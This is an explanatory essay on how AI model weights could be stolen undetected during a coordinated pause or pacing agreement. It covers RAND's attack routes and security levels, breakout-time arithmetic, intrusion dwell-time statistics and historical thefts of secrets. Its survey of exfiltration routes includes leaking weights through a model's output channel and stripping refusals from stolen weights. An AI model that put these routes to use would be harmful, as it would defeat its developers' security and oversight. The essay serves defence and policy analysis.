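# Undetected theft of AI model weights and the silent failure of a coordinated pause

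## What does an AI pause hold back, and why can it be copied without anyone noticing?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers until the output is useful. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has those files and enough chips can run the model.

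A coordinated pause is an agreement among several developers or states to stop advancing AI capabilities for a time. The hold is the period during which developers keep the weights of their strongest existing models but neither release them nor build on them. A thief who copies the weights during the hold gains the capability that everyone else agreed to leave alone. A silent failure occurs when such a theft has defeated the purpose of the pause, but the participants don't know it and keep making the sacrifices the pause requires. Few authors have written about silent failure directly, so much of the reasoning has to start from work on related problems.

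### What the files are, and what a thief still needs

In a study of how to protect model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would want them more than any other part of an AI system. Weights are the product of everything expensive that went into the model, namely computing, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, but running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

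RAND put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download the weights of one such model, Kimi K3. The download was 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits the model's published description, *Kimi K3*, which gives 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits, or half a byte, each. Those parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the remainder is presumably scaling factors and parts stored more precisely.

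The leading American developers do not publish the file sizes of their models, but Kimi K3 was close to their public models in ability. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar scores do not prove similar sizes, and a model held back by a pause could be several times larger, but a few terabytes is a sensible guess at the scale. A portable drive can hold 1.56 terabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that much in about three and a half hours.

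According to RAND, a thief who has the files also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the network that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is far less information, many engineers have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, said in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief cannot always infer the architecture fully and needs some expertise in machine learning, but that these are "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. The page for Kimi K3 lists an ordinary commercial product, a Dell server with Nvidia chips, as a compatible machine, though running a model for millions of users takes data centres.

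The developer's safeguards do little once the weights are stolen. A company can monitor what customers ask a model on its own servers, but it can't monitor a copy running elsewhere. Training the model to refuse requests does not help much either because, as Nevo pointed out, anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

Two kinds of buyer or thief would want such a copy. The first wants to catch up. Nevo thought a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Capabilities can be extracted without the weights, so the accusation is evidence of motive but not of weight theft. The second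 kind wants to do one terrible thing with the model. This worried Nevo more, because it wouldn't matter to such a thief if the owner had a better model a few months later.

### Pausing and pacing in 2026

No coordinated pause was in force in early December 2026, but there was a good deal of support for being able to slow down, some of it from people who run the companies that would have to.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. The list later grew to 1,386 names. The statement asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and institutions that the world could use to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it does not call for a pause. It argues that such tools do not exist and that no company or country will slow down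 alone.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so that researchers could use the time to make them safer. The weights would have to stay secret for roughly that long. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, also agreed that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

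By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). One of Amodei's main objections was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. By December, Amodei seems to have turned that objection into a condition. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei called the chances "very low" but added "we should try", according to *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026).

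The only agreement that companies have signed lists no pause among its commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under deadlines that followed in December, the companies are to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also share data on how fast their models are improving, but *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow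 down AI?* (Euronews, 2026) found that they disagree about how to measure the pace and when to slow it.

Pausing and pacing create much the same problem of theft. A company that paces may finish a model and then withhold it while evaluators examine it, while a company that pauses withholds the models it already has. In both cases, the weights of a very capable model are stored for months or years, and the plan depends on nobody else having them. A verifiable freeze does not solve this problem, because inspectors can confirm that every declared data centre has stopped training without learning whether one of the parties, or an outsider, has a copy of another party's weights.

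### What makes weights different from other stolen things

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of its owner's systems, leaves the original untouched, so a developer who takes inventory after a theft of weights finds every file present and unaltered. By contrast, a plant that handles enriched uranium measures what comes in and goes out and checks the difference against its stock. Measurement error can hide small thefts spread over time, but a large enough theft shows up as a shortfall. Any evidence of stolen weights is indirect, such as an entry in an access log or unusual network traffic, and it helps only if someone recorded it and recognises what it means. RAND regards the size of the files as a help to the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unseen than a page of text.

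The theft also cannot be undone. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked beyond recall, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks are known because they became public, but an intelligence service that keeps its copy secret gives no such notice. Recovering stolen uranium takes it away from the thief, but police who seize a drive of stolen weights have no way of knowing how many other copies exist.

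Nor can the owner change what the thief took. A stolen password or encryption key is as easy to copy as weights are, and its theft leaves as little trace, but the owner can issue a new key and the old one stops working. The owner need not even know of a theft: many organisations replace keys on a schedule, so that an undiscovered theft loses its value by itself. This works because a key is only useful at a lock that the owner controls. Weights run on the thief's own machines and need nothing from the owner. Training a new model gives the developer a second model and leaves the stolen one exactly as capable as it was. (There is a narrow exception. A thief who gets only encrypted files, without the key, has nothing usable. But a model normally has to be decrypted in order to run, so in everyday operation a readable copy exists somewhere.)

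Stolen weights normally lose value because newer models soon overtake them. When Rodriguez raised this in an interview with Nevo, Nevo agreed that it was relevant to competition between countries. Neither of them discussed a pause, but a pause stops its participants from producing those newer models. The stolen copy then stays at or near the frontier for as long as the pause lasts, and a thief who keeps working moves ahead of the frontier. Whether that is enough to defeat the pause depends on what the thief can do with the copy and on the thief's breakout time, which is the time needed to reach a level defined as dangerous.

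### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories and notes that attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. This section groups them into five broad routes.

- An outsider can break in over the network, through flawed software or a stolen login.
- The model's own output channel, which sends answers to users all day, can carry information about the weights out with them, openly or hidden.
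- An insider with legitimate access can copy the files, whether from conviction, for money or under threat.
- Somebody with physical access can get at the machines on which the weights sit.
- A supplier of software, hardware or services can bring the attacker in, knowingly or not.

In the best-known attack through a supplier, which began in 2019, hackers probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with the software company SolarWinds' updates and used them to get into about 18,000 organisations. They picked out more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. By the estimate Nevo gave, they had about 14 months before anyone caught them.

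Strong security on one route does not make up for weakness on another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy. RAND also warned that known attacks are a biased sample, because victims are least likely to discover the most capable attackers. It added that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, but the study it cites measured how long software flaws stay unknown, not how long intruders do.

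### The Security Levels and what developers claim

RAND proposed five Security Levels to describe how well an organisation protects its weights. Each is defined by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, with moderate effort |
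| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

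Developers claim security well below the highest level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 Standard, whose security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors". According to the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of the company's policy keeps those measures, extends them to insiders and includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's did not specify which attackers its security standard was meant to stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. It also reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then in limited release. Gaining use of a model is less serious than copying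 its weights, but the group still got past a restriction on who could have the model.

A single company may not be able to protect its weights against top-priority state operations, which SL3 does not claim to stop. Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* concedes that some of the countermeasures it once envisaged for more capable models would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, although its example is misuse by states, not theft. A pause would make this gap more serious because stealing the held weights would be the quickest way around the agreement, making them a natural target for such operations.

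## When does a theft mean that the pause has failed?

A theft of held weights does not always defeat a pause. The thief may have no way to run the model, or may gain nothing from it that isn't already free to download. A silent failure needs three things to be true at once:

- Someone has copied the weights without permission.
- The thief can use them in a way that the pause should prevent.
- The participants do not know.

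The literature on pauses has no standard definition, so this is a working one. The word "can" means that the failure starts before the thief does any harm. Participants give up income and progress in return for the assurance that nobody has a certain capability, and they lose that assurance once a thief could switch the model on tomorrow, whatever the thief decides to do. "Participants" means all of them. If a victim discovers a theft and hides it, its partners keep giving up income and progress for a pause that has failed, so for them the failure is still silent.

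### Theft, first harmful use and discovery

The theft happens when a copy of the model leaves the developer's control. The first harmful use is the first time the thief does something with the model that the pause should prevent, such as planning a cyberattack or building a stronger successor. Discovery comes when the victim learns of the theft, and the time from theft to discovery is the silent interval. The first harmful use can come at any time after the theft, even after discovery. A criminal with a plan would probably act within weeks, while an intelligence service might keep its copy unused for years in case the agreement collapses.

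Discovering a theft does not recover the stolen copy, so it is useful only for what the participants can still do in response. If the thief is preparing a single attack, they must discover the theft early enough to warn the targets or improve their defences before the attack happens. They have more time if the thief is building a stronger model, but they must still discover the theft before the thief's lead becomes too large to counter.

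The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out such a deadline for a related problem, in which a country that has agreed to pause secretly resumes development. Let D be the time until the other side detects the secret work, L the time it then needs to restart its own work, and T the time the cheater needs to catch up with the paused leader. The leader stays ahead only if

D + L < T

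Cheating has to be detected within T, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the leader, unless the pause is due to end sooner, in which case the leader restarts on schedule. T gets shorter as the pause goes on, because the stock of chips keeps growing while model development is paused. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year of honest pausing needs 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74. Suppose the participants consider detection within a year good enough. A secret programme that begins in month 12 and is detected ten months later meets that standard, but by then the cheater has been ahead for over a month. These numbers are hypothetical and are not estimates for any real country.

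Gan does not model theft, but the analysis is easy to extend to it. A thief with the leader's model has already caught up, so T is zero and no detection is fast enough to preserve the lead. The leader must instead respond before the thief's advantage becomes decisive. Gan calculates how long that takes for two countries with equal models and equal computing power, assuming that a lead is decisive when it equals the progress a developer working at full speed would make in the first 12 months. The other side then has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, about 7 after one year and less than 4 after two. A thief with fewer chips would take longer to gain a decisive lead.

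### What the pause is for

People want a pause for different reasons, and which thefts matter depends on the reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists as reasons autonomous AI systems that could threaten human survival, military AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment, and points out that signatories would have to agree on both the limit and the reason for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the variety of reasons as an advantage, since people who do not worry about AI systems with the wrong goals may still support a halt. This variety probably makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also means that after a theft one partner could think the pause has failed while another thinks it is working.

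Most of these reasons reflect one of three purposes. One is to gain time for safety research, which many supporters, including Amodei, want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so countries would probably have to coordinate. A theft defeats this purpose if the thief can build on the model to reach a dangerous level of capability before the research is ready. If the thief only runs the model, the researchers usually have as much time as before.

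There is an exception when developers use the time to make the held model itself safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of a new model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it while the company improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests. There is no sign that anyone stole the model, but the new classifiers would not make a copy stolen during those weeks any safer.

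Another purpose of a pause is to keep a capability from spreading, such as the ability to design a dangerous virus. This purpose is the easiest to defeat because the thief only has to run the model or pass it to someone who will, without improving it. The pause can therefore fail within days of the theft.

The last purpose is to keep rivals level, or at least to stop any from gaining on the others. The campaign group PauseAI argues that countries and companies cannot be expected to pause for long if their competitors do not. Each participant therefore pauses on the condition that its rivals will not gain from its pause, and a rival that steals a model breaks this condition even if it never uses the copy dangerously. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American companies could use a lead over China to slow down and work on safety, but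 would lose that lead if China stole a model that can do AI research by itself.

### Four thieves

A criminal group that steals the weights but has no chips cannot yet run the model. The pause has not failed, but it could fail as soon as the group rents a suitable server, publishes the weights or finds a buyer. Banerjee guesses in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, although he doubts that the weights are worth much if free models are only a few months behind.

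If the group gets a server, whether the pause has failed depends on its purpose. A pause meant to stop the capability from spreading has failed, because one running copy may be enough for one terrible attack. The theft does not threaten a pause meant to allow time for safety research, because developing a stronger model takes far more computing power than running a stolen one. Rodriguez and Cox make a similar point about Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. They report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

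Limits on training would do little to stop the group from running the model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose to prevent dangerous models by restricting the computing power available for large training runs. This works against someone who has yet to train a model, but the victim of a theft has already done the training. (Some of their other measures, such as chips that can run only approved models, would matter more here.)

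If the thief is a state outside the pause with large data centres, the pause fails for every purpose. The state can run many copies of the model, use them to speed up its own research and ignore the limits that bind everyone else. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times as fast. At best, the thief would then make five years' progress in one.

Finke considers the case where a state outside an agreement suddenly gets enough chips to compete, and recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long, so the signatories would have a chance to stay ahead. If a thief already has data centres, however, they would have no construction to watch. Finke also suggests that a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count in international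 law as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can be a ground for leaving a treaty, but signatories can't invoke that ground if they don't know about the change.

**A participant that steals from a partner.** This case is harder to judge. If inspectors watch the thief's data centres well enough, it may be unable to use the copy while it stays in the agreement, which would preserve the time for safety research. But the theft still changes the balance between the rivals, because the thief could leave the agreement with its partner's best model as well as its own. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up, and the leader relies on that year to respond. An undetected theft removes that year without the leader knowing, so the leader keeps planning around it.

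Openness between the partners could make such a theft more useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who supports a verified slowdown, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would help outsiders check what the companies are doing, but it would also give each partner much of what it needs to run and improve another's model, with the weights as the main thing missing.

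If a thief steals a model that open models already match, the theft is a crime and a security failure, but the pause has not failed, because the thief could have downloaded the same capability. The open models must match the stolen one in the capability that worries the participants. A stolen model with the same average test scores as an open one might still be much better at finding flaws in software.

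Whether a theft means the pause has failed can also change over time. If developers outside the pause keep releasing stronger open models, one will eventually match the stolen model, and the stolen copy will then give the thief nothing that the open model doesn't. This does not happen if the pause covers open models too.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time an actor needs to reach a level defined as dangerous. The term comes from nuclear policy. The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's programme so that the country would stay at least a year away from having a bomb. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would have that year to notice and respond.

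A proposal from September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. It would permit only models weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from them would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or would let people carry out attacks with engineered viruses. The limit would have to be well below the danger line, because a cheater starting just below that line could cross it before anyone noticed.

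The proposal asks for a breakout time of years because nobody can measure breakout time well. Each model speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may go much faster than the fifth before it. The proposal assumes that governments need about a year to react. If they aim for three years and the actual breakout time is one, they still have enough time to react, but if they aim for one year, they might get only four months. Breakout time also depends on the number of chips, so a weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might leave the same breakout time as a stronger one.

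This calculation starts from the strongest model that people are allowed to use. During a hold, however, developers store stronger models, and a thief would start from one of those. The pause's breakout time is therefore only the time a thief would need starting from the strongest weights that could be stolen. This is one reason the proposal would destroy the weights of some existing models.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. On its capability scale, 100 is dangerous, the strongest permitted model is at 60 and a held model is at 80. A well-equipped team needs 12 months to get from 60 to 70, 9 more to reach 80, 6 more to reach 90 and 3 more to reach 100. For teams with fewer chips, the example uses Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a quarter of the chips gives half the speed.

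| Starting point | Chips | Months to the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted model (60) | Full set | 30 |
| Stolen model (80) | Full set | 9 |
| Stolen model (80) | A quarter | 18 |
| Stolen model (80) | One hundredth | 90 |

The stolen model covers half the distance but saves 70% of the time, because the thief skips the slowest steps. If the participants need three months to respond, they have 27 months to notice a cheater who starts from the permitted model, but only six to notice a thief with a full set of chips. Inspections that reliably find a secret programme within a year are fast enough to catch the cheater but too slow for the thief. Participants who do not know about the theft still believe that they have 30 months, when they have nine.

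The thief might take longer than this. Banerjee points out that weights reveal few of the methods used in training, so the thief may struggle to build the next model. If each remaining step took 50% longer, the 9 months would become 13.5, which is still less than half of what the participants expect.

### Would rivals catch up anyway?

One objection is that theft adds little because rivals learn much by other means. They can question a public model millions of times and train their own on the answers (distillation). They can also pick up methods from publications, former employees and leaks. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. In Gan's example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader,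 although this figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it. If a rival is only seven months behind and still learning quickly, a theft saves it perhaps half a year.

This argument is good for an ordinary race between companies that sell their models, but much weaker for a model its developer has not released, because distillation needs the model's answers and outsiders cannot get them. The rival can still imitate older models, but that will not show it what the unreleased one can do.

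Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much the spread of knowledge shortens the time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader. At the assumed rate of spread, the follower catches up in 12 months. At half that rate, it takes 14.9 months. At zero, a case Gan does not calculate, the same follower working on its own takes about 20 months. So the better a pause blocks the other ways of learning, the more time a thief saves by taking the weights.

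Leaked methods are also a poorer substitute for weights during a pause than before it. A rival with the weights can skip the training run, but one that has only learned how the model was made still has to train its own, and most pause agreements would limit and inspect large training runs.

The objection still partly applies if the model was on sale before the pause began, because rivals may already have collected many of its answers. It also partly applies if selected customers or outside researchers use the model during the hold, since some answers could leak. It is weakest for a model that the developer finished but never released, and pacing would produce more of those.

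## How late have past thefts of secrets been discovered, and by what?

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes widely used figures on dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before someone detects it. In the 2025 investigations covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% the year before. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributed the rise to organisations seeing more of what happens on their own networks. Outsiders alerted victims in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%.

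An AI developer might conclude that it would probably notice even a spy within about four months. The figures don't support that.

### What the medians leave out

Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that somebody has found, so its published median time to discovery gives no information about the never-discovered share, which is the fraction of thefts that victims would not discover however long they waited. Suppose, for illustration, that spies break into 100 networks and the victims eventually find 40 of the intrusions, half of them within 122 days. Investigators would report a median of 122 days, even though only 20 of the 100 victims noticed within that time and 60 never noticed. The median would be the same if the victims had missed no intrusions or nine in ten.

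The same correction applies to the 52%. If victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 40 discovered cases, they did so in about 21 of the 100 intrusions.

That percentage also mixes spies with criminals, who often want the victim to know. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. An intelligence service that has copied a model has no reason to reveal it. Of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were after money and only 16% engaged in espionage, so the overall figures are a poor guide to the thieves who would matter most during a pause.

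Dwell time also differs from the silent interval, which starts with the theft rather than the break-in. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 January, copies the weights on 11 January and goes unnoticed until 3 May. The dwell time is 122 days. The silent interval is 112 days if the victim realises on 3 May that the weights are gone, but the victim may well not. Mandiant describes skilled intruders who clear the system logs, which makes it nearly impossible for investigators to work out when data left the network, so a victim who knows about the intruder still has to guess about the theft.

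### The CIA's hacking tools

Individual thefts are better documented. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7", and began to publish descriptions of them. The CIA learned of the theft from this announcement. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen the data in spring 2016. Prosecutors later dated the copying to 20 April, so the theft went undetected for about ten and a half months. In 2024 a judge sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

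Seven months after the announcement, the task force still could not determine how much data was missing, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The tools had been on a development network that did not monitor user activity. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The network had nevertheless passed its accreditation and met every requirement the agency had at the time.

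The task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that this was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems, the computers that individual units ran outside the main network. This is strong evidence because the victim wrote it about itself in an internal document. The public has an excerpt only because prosecutors introduced it in court, after which Senator Wyden's office obtained it from the Justice Department. But the report concerns an unusually badly monitored network, and a developer that keeps good logs should be more likely to notice a theft.

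More encouragingly for anyone guarding model weights, the task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the separate folder holding the final versions of the tools. This was partly because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, about the size of a frontier model, harder to get out. The task force also noted that WikiLeaks had published older versions even though the folder held better ones, but that evidence would be missing if a thief published nothing.

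### Linwei Ding and Google

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took not model weights but files about the chips and software that let the company's data centres train and run large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google logged employees' file transfers and had a system for detecting data leaving its network. Ding copied text from the original files into the Notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. He transferred more than 1,000 files this way without anyone noticing.

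Google's monitoring caught a later upload. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, sent more files to a second personal account, and by 8 December a Google investigator was asking about them. Ding said he had uploaded them as evidence of his work at Google. He signed a statement that said all copies had been deleted but did not mention the files he had taken earlier.

Google found those around 29 December, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads. By then he had resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The first upload had gone unnoticed for 19 months and the last for almost eight months.

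Google was in a much better position than the CIA because its records showed the theft as soon as somebody searched them. Apart from the December alert, which came three weeks before the search and was arguably a reason to look, Google had no reason to search until Ding started pitching to investors. A thief who stayed away from conferences might have kept the secret longer, although Ding's resignation might have prompted a search anyway.

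Ding's method would not have worked on weights, because nobody can paste terabytes into a notes app.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, after hearing evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would do so, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September Ding received a sentence of just under a year in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months, as Rosen reported in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*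 (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The atomic spies

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb had armed guards, background checks and censors who read the mail. Several people passed its secrets to the Soviet Union anyway, and the United States took years to identify most of the spies.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, had been spying since 1941. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. British security officers had vetted him more than once and let him keep working. American codebreakers, in a project later known as Venona, found the evidence that led to him. Soviet encryption relied on pads of random numbers that were safe only if nobody used a page twice, but during the war the Soviets had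 issued duplicate pages, which let the codebreakers read parts of some old telegrams. One from 1944 described a scientific paper that Fuchs had written, and by September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the FBI had identified him as the likely source. He confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he described the bomb to the courier.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos as a teenager, approached Soviet intelligence in October 1944. A Soviet telegram the next month gave his full name, but American codebreakers could not read it until years later. The FBI opened its investigation in 1950, over five years after the first contact. Agents questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess. Prosecutors never charged him, partly because using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them. The public learned about Hall only in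 the mid-1990s, after the government released the telegrams.

George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, got away more completely. He served in the US Army and worked at two sites of the bomb project, Oak Ridge and Dayton, between 1944 and 1946, then left for the Soviet Union in 1948. The FBI investigated in the 1950s, when he was out of reach, and kept the matter quiet. Most people first heard of him in November 2007, about 60 years after the espionage, when Russia chose to announce that Vladimir Putin had given him a posthumous award for helping to build the Soviet bomb.

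A defector exposed one theft much sooner. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave Soviet intelligence small samples of uranium in the summer of 1945. That September, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with secret documents that pointed to Nunn May. The theft of the samples went undetected for a matter of weeks, but it could easily have gone undetected for years without Gouzenko.

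The security system around the bomb project did not detect any of these thefts while they were going on. The telegrams exposed Fuchs and Hall because of a mistake in Moscow unrelated to security at Los Alamos, and the codebreakers were lucky in which messages they could read. According to a later count by the US National Security Agency, they read about half of the Soviet state security service's telegrams from 1944, but under 2% of those from 1945. They might never have noticed a spy who first appeared in the telegrams a year later than Hall.

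### The American warheads

In the case of the W88, a nuclear warhead for American submarine missiles, even the theft is partly uncertain. In 1995 someone brought the CIA a Chinese government document, dated 1988, that contained classified information about the W88 and several other American warheads. If the date is right, China had held at least some of the information for about seven years. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, for reasons nobody outside China seems to know, so the United States may have discovered the loss because China wanted it to.

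A US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles. In their damage assessment that year, the intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they could not determine whether China had any blueprints, or how much of its progress came from spying and how much from open publications, contacts between scientists and its own research. Scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox committee for drawing conclusions that its evidence did not support.

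Investigators never established who had given away the W88. In 1999 they found that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied nuclear weapons files to unprotected computers and portable tapes, mostly in 1993 and 1994. This copying was unrelated to the suspected theft they were investigating, and the laboratory had failed to act on it for five years. Nobody showed that the files had reached China or anyone else. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling information and received an apology from the judge.

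This matters for a pause because partners would need to agree on what had happened. The United States had a document from the other side and several years to investigate, but its institutions still disagreed about how much had been lost.

### What gave the thefts away

Victims sometimes discover a theft through their own monitoring. In July and August 2014, hackers whom American officials linked to China copied the US Office of Personnel Management's files of security clearance investigations, which covered more than 21 million people. The agency's staff discovered the intruders eight or nine months later, in April 2015, when new security tools detected suspicious traffic leaving the network.

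| Case | Theft | Discovery | Silent interval | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | June 1945 (spying from 1941) | September 1949 | Over 4 years | Decoded messages |
| Hall | From October 1944 | 1950 | Over 5 years | Decoded messages |
| Koval | 1944 to 1946 | FBI inquiry in the 1950s; Russian award in 2007 | Several years | Unclear; Russia later confirmed it |
| Nunn May | Summer 1945 | September 1945 | Weeks | Defector |
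| W88 information (extent disputed) | By 1988 | 1995 | About 7 years or more | Document from a person China probably sent |
| Personnel office | July to August 2014 | April 2015 | 8 to 9 months | The victim's monitoring |
| Vault 7 | April 2016 | March 2017 | 10½ months | Publication |
| Ding | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 2023 | 19 months from the first upload | The thief's appearance before investors |

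The victim's own monitoring revealed one of the eight thefts, and perhaps partly revealed a second if Google gets some credit for the December alert. In most of the other cases the information came from the thief's side, through a telegram, a defector, a website or a speech to investors, and the victims had little control over these sources.

That looks much worse than Mandiant's 52%, but the two figures cover different kinds of theft. Mandiant mostly sees outsiders who break into a network and leave unfamiliar software or odd connections behind. Six of the eight cases in the table involved people with legitimate access, whose copying looked a lot like their work. The personnel office breach is the only clear case of hacking from outside, and the only one that monitoring caught. Eight cases are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense, and it suggests that a developer should worry more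 about undetected insider theft than its experience with hackers would lead it to.

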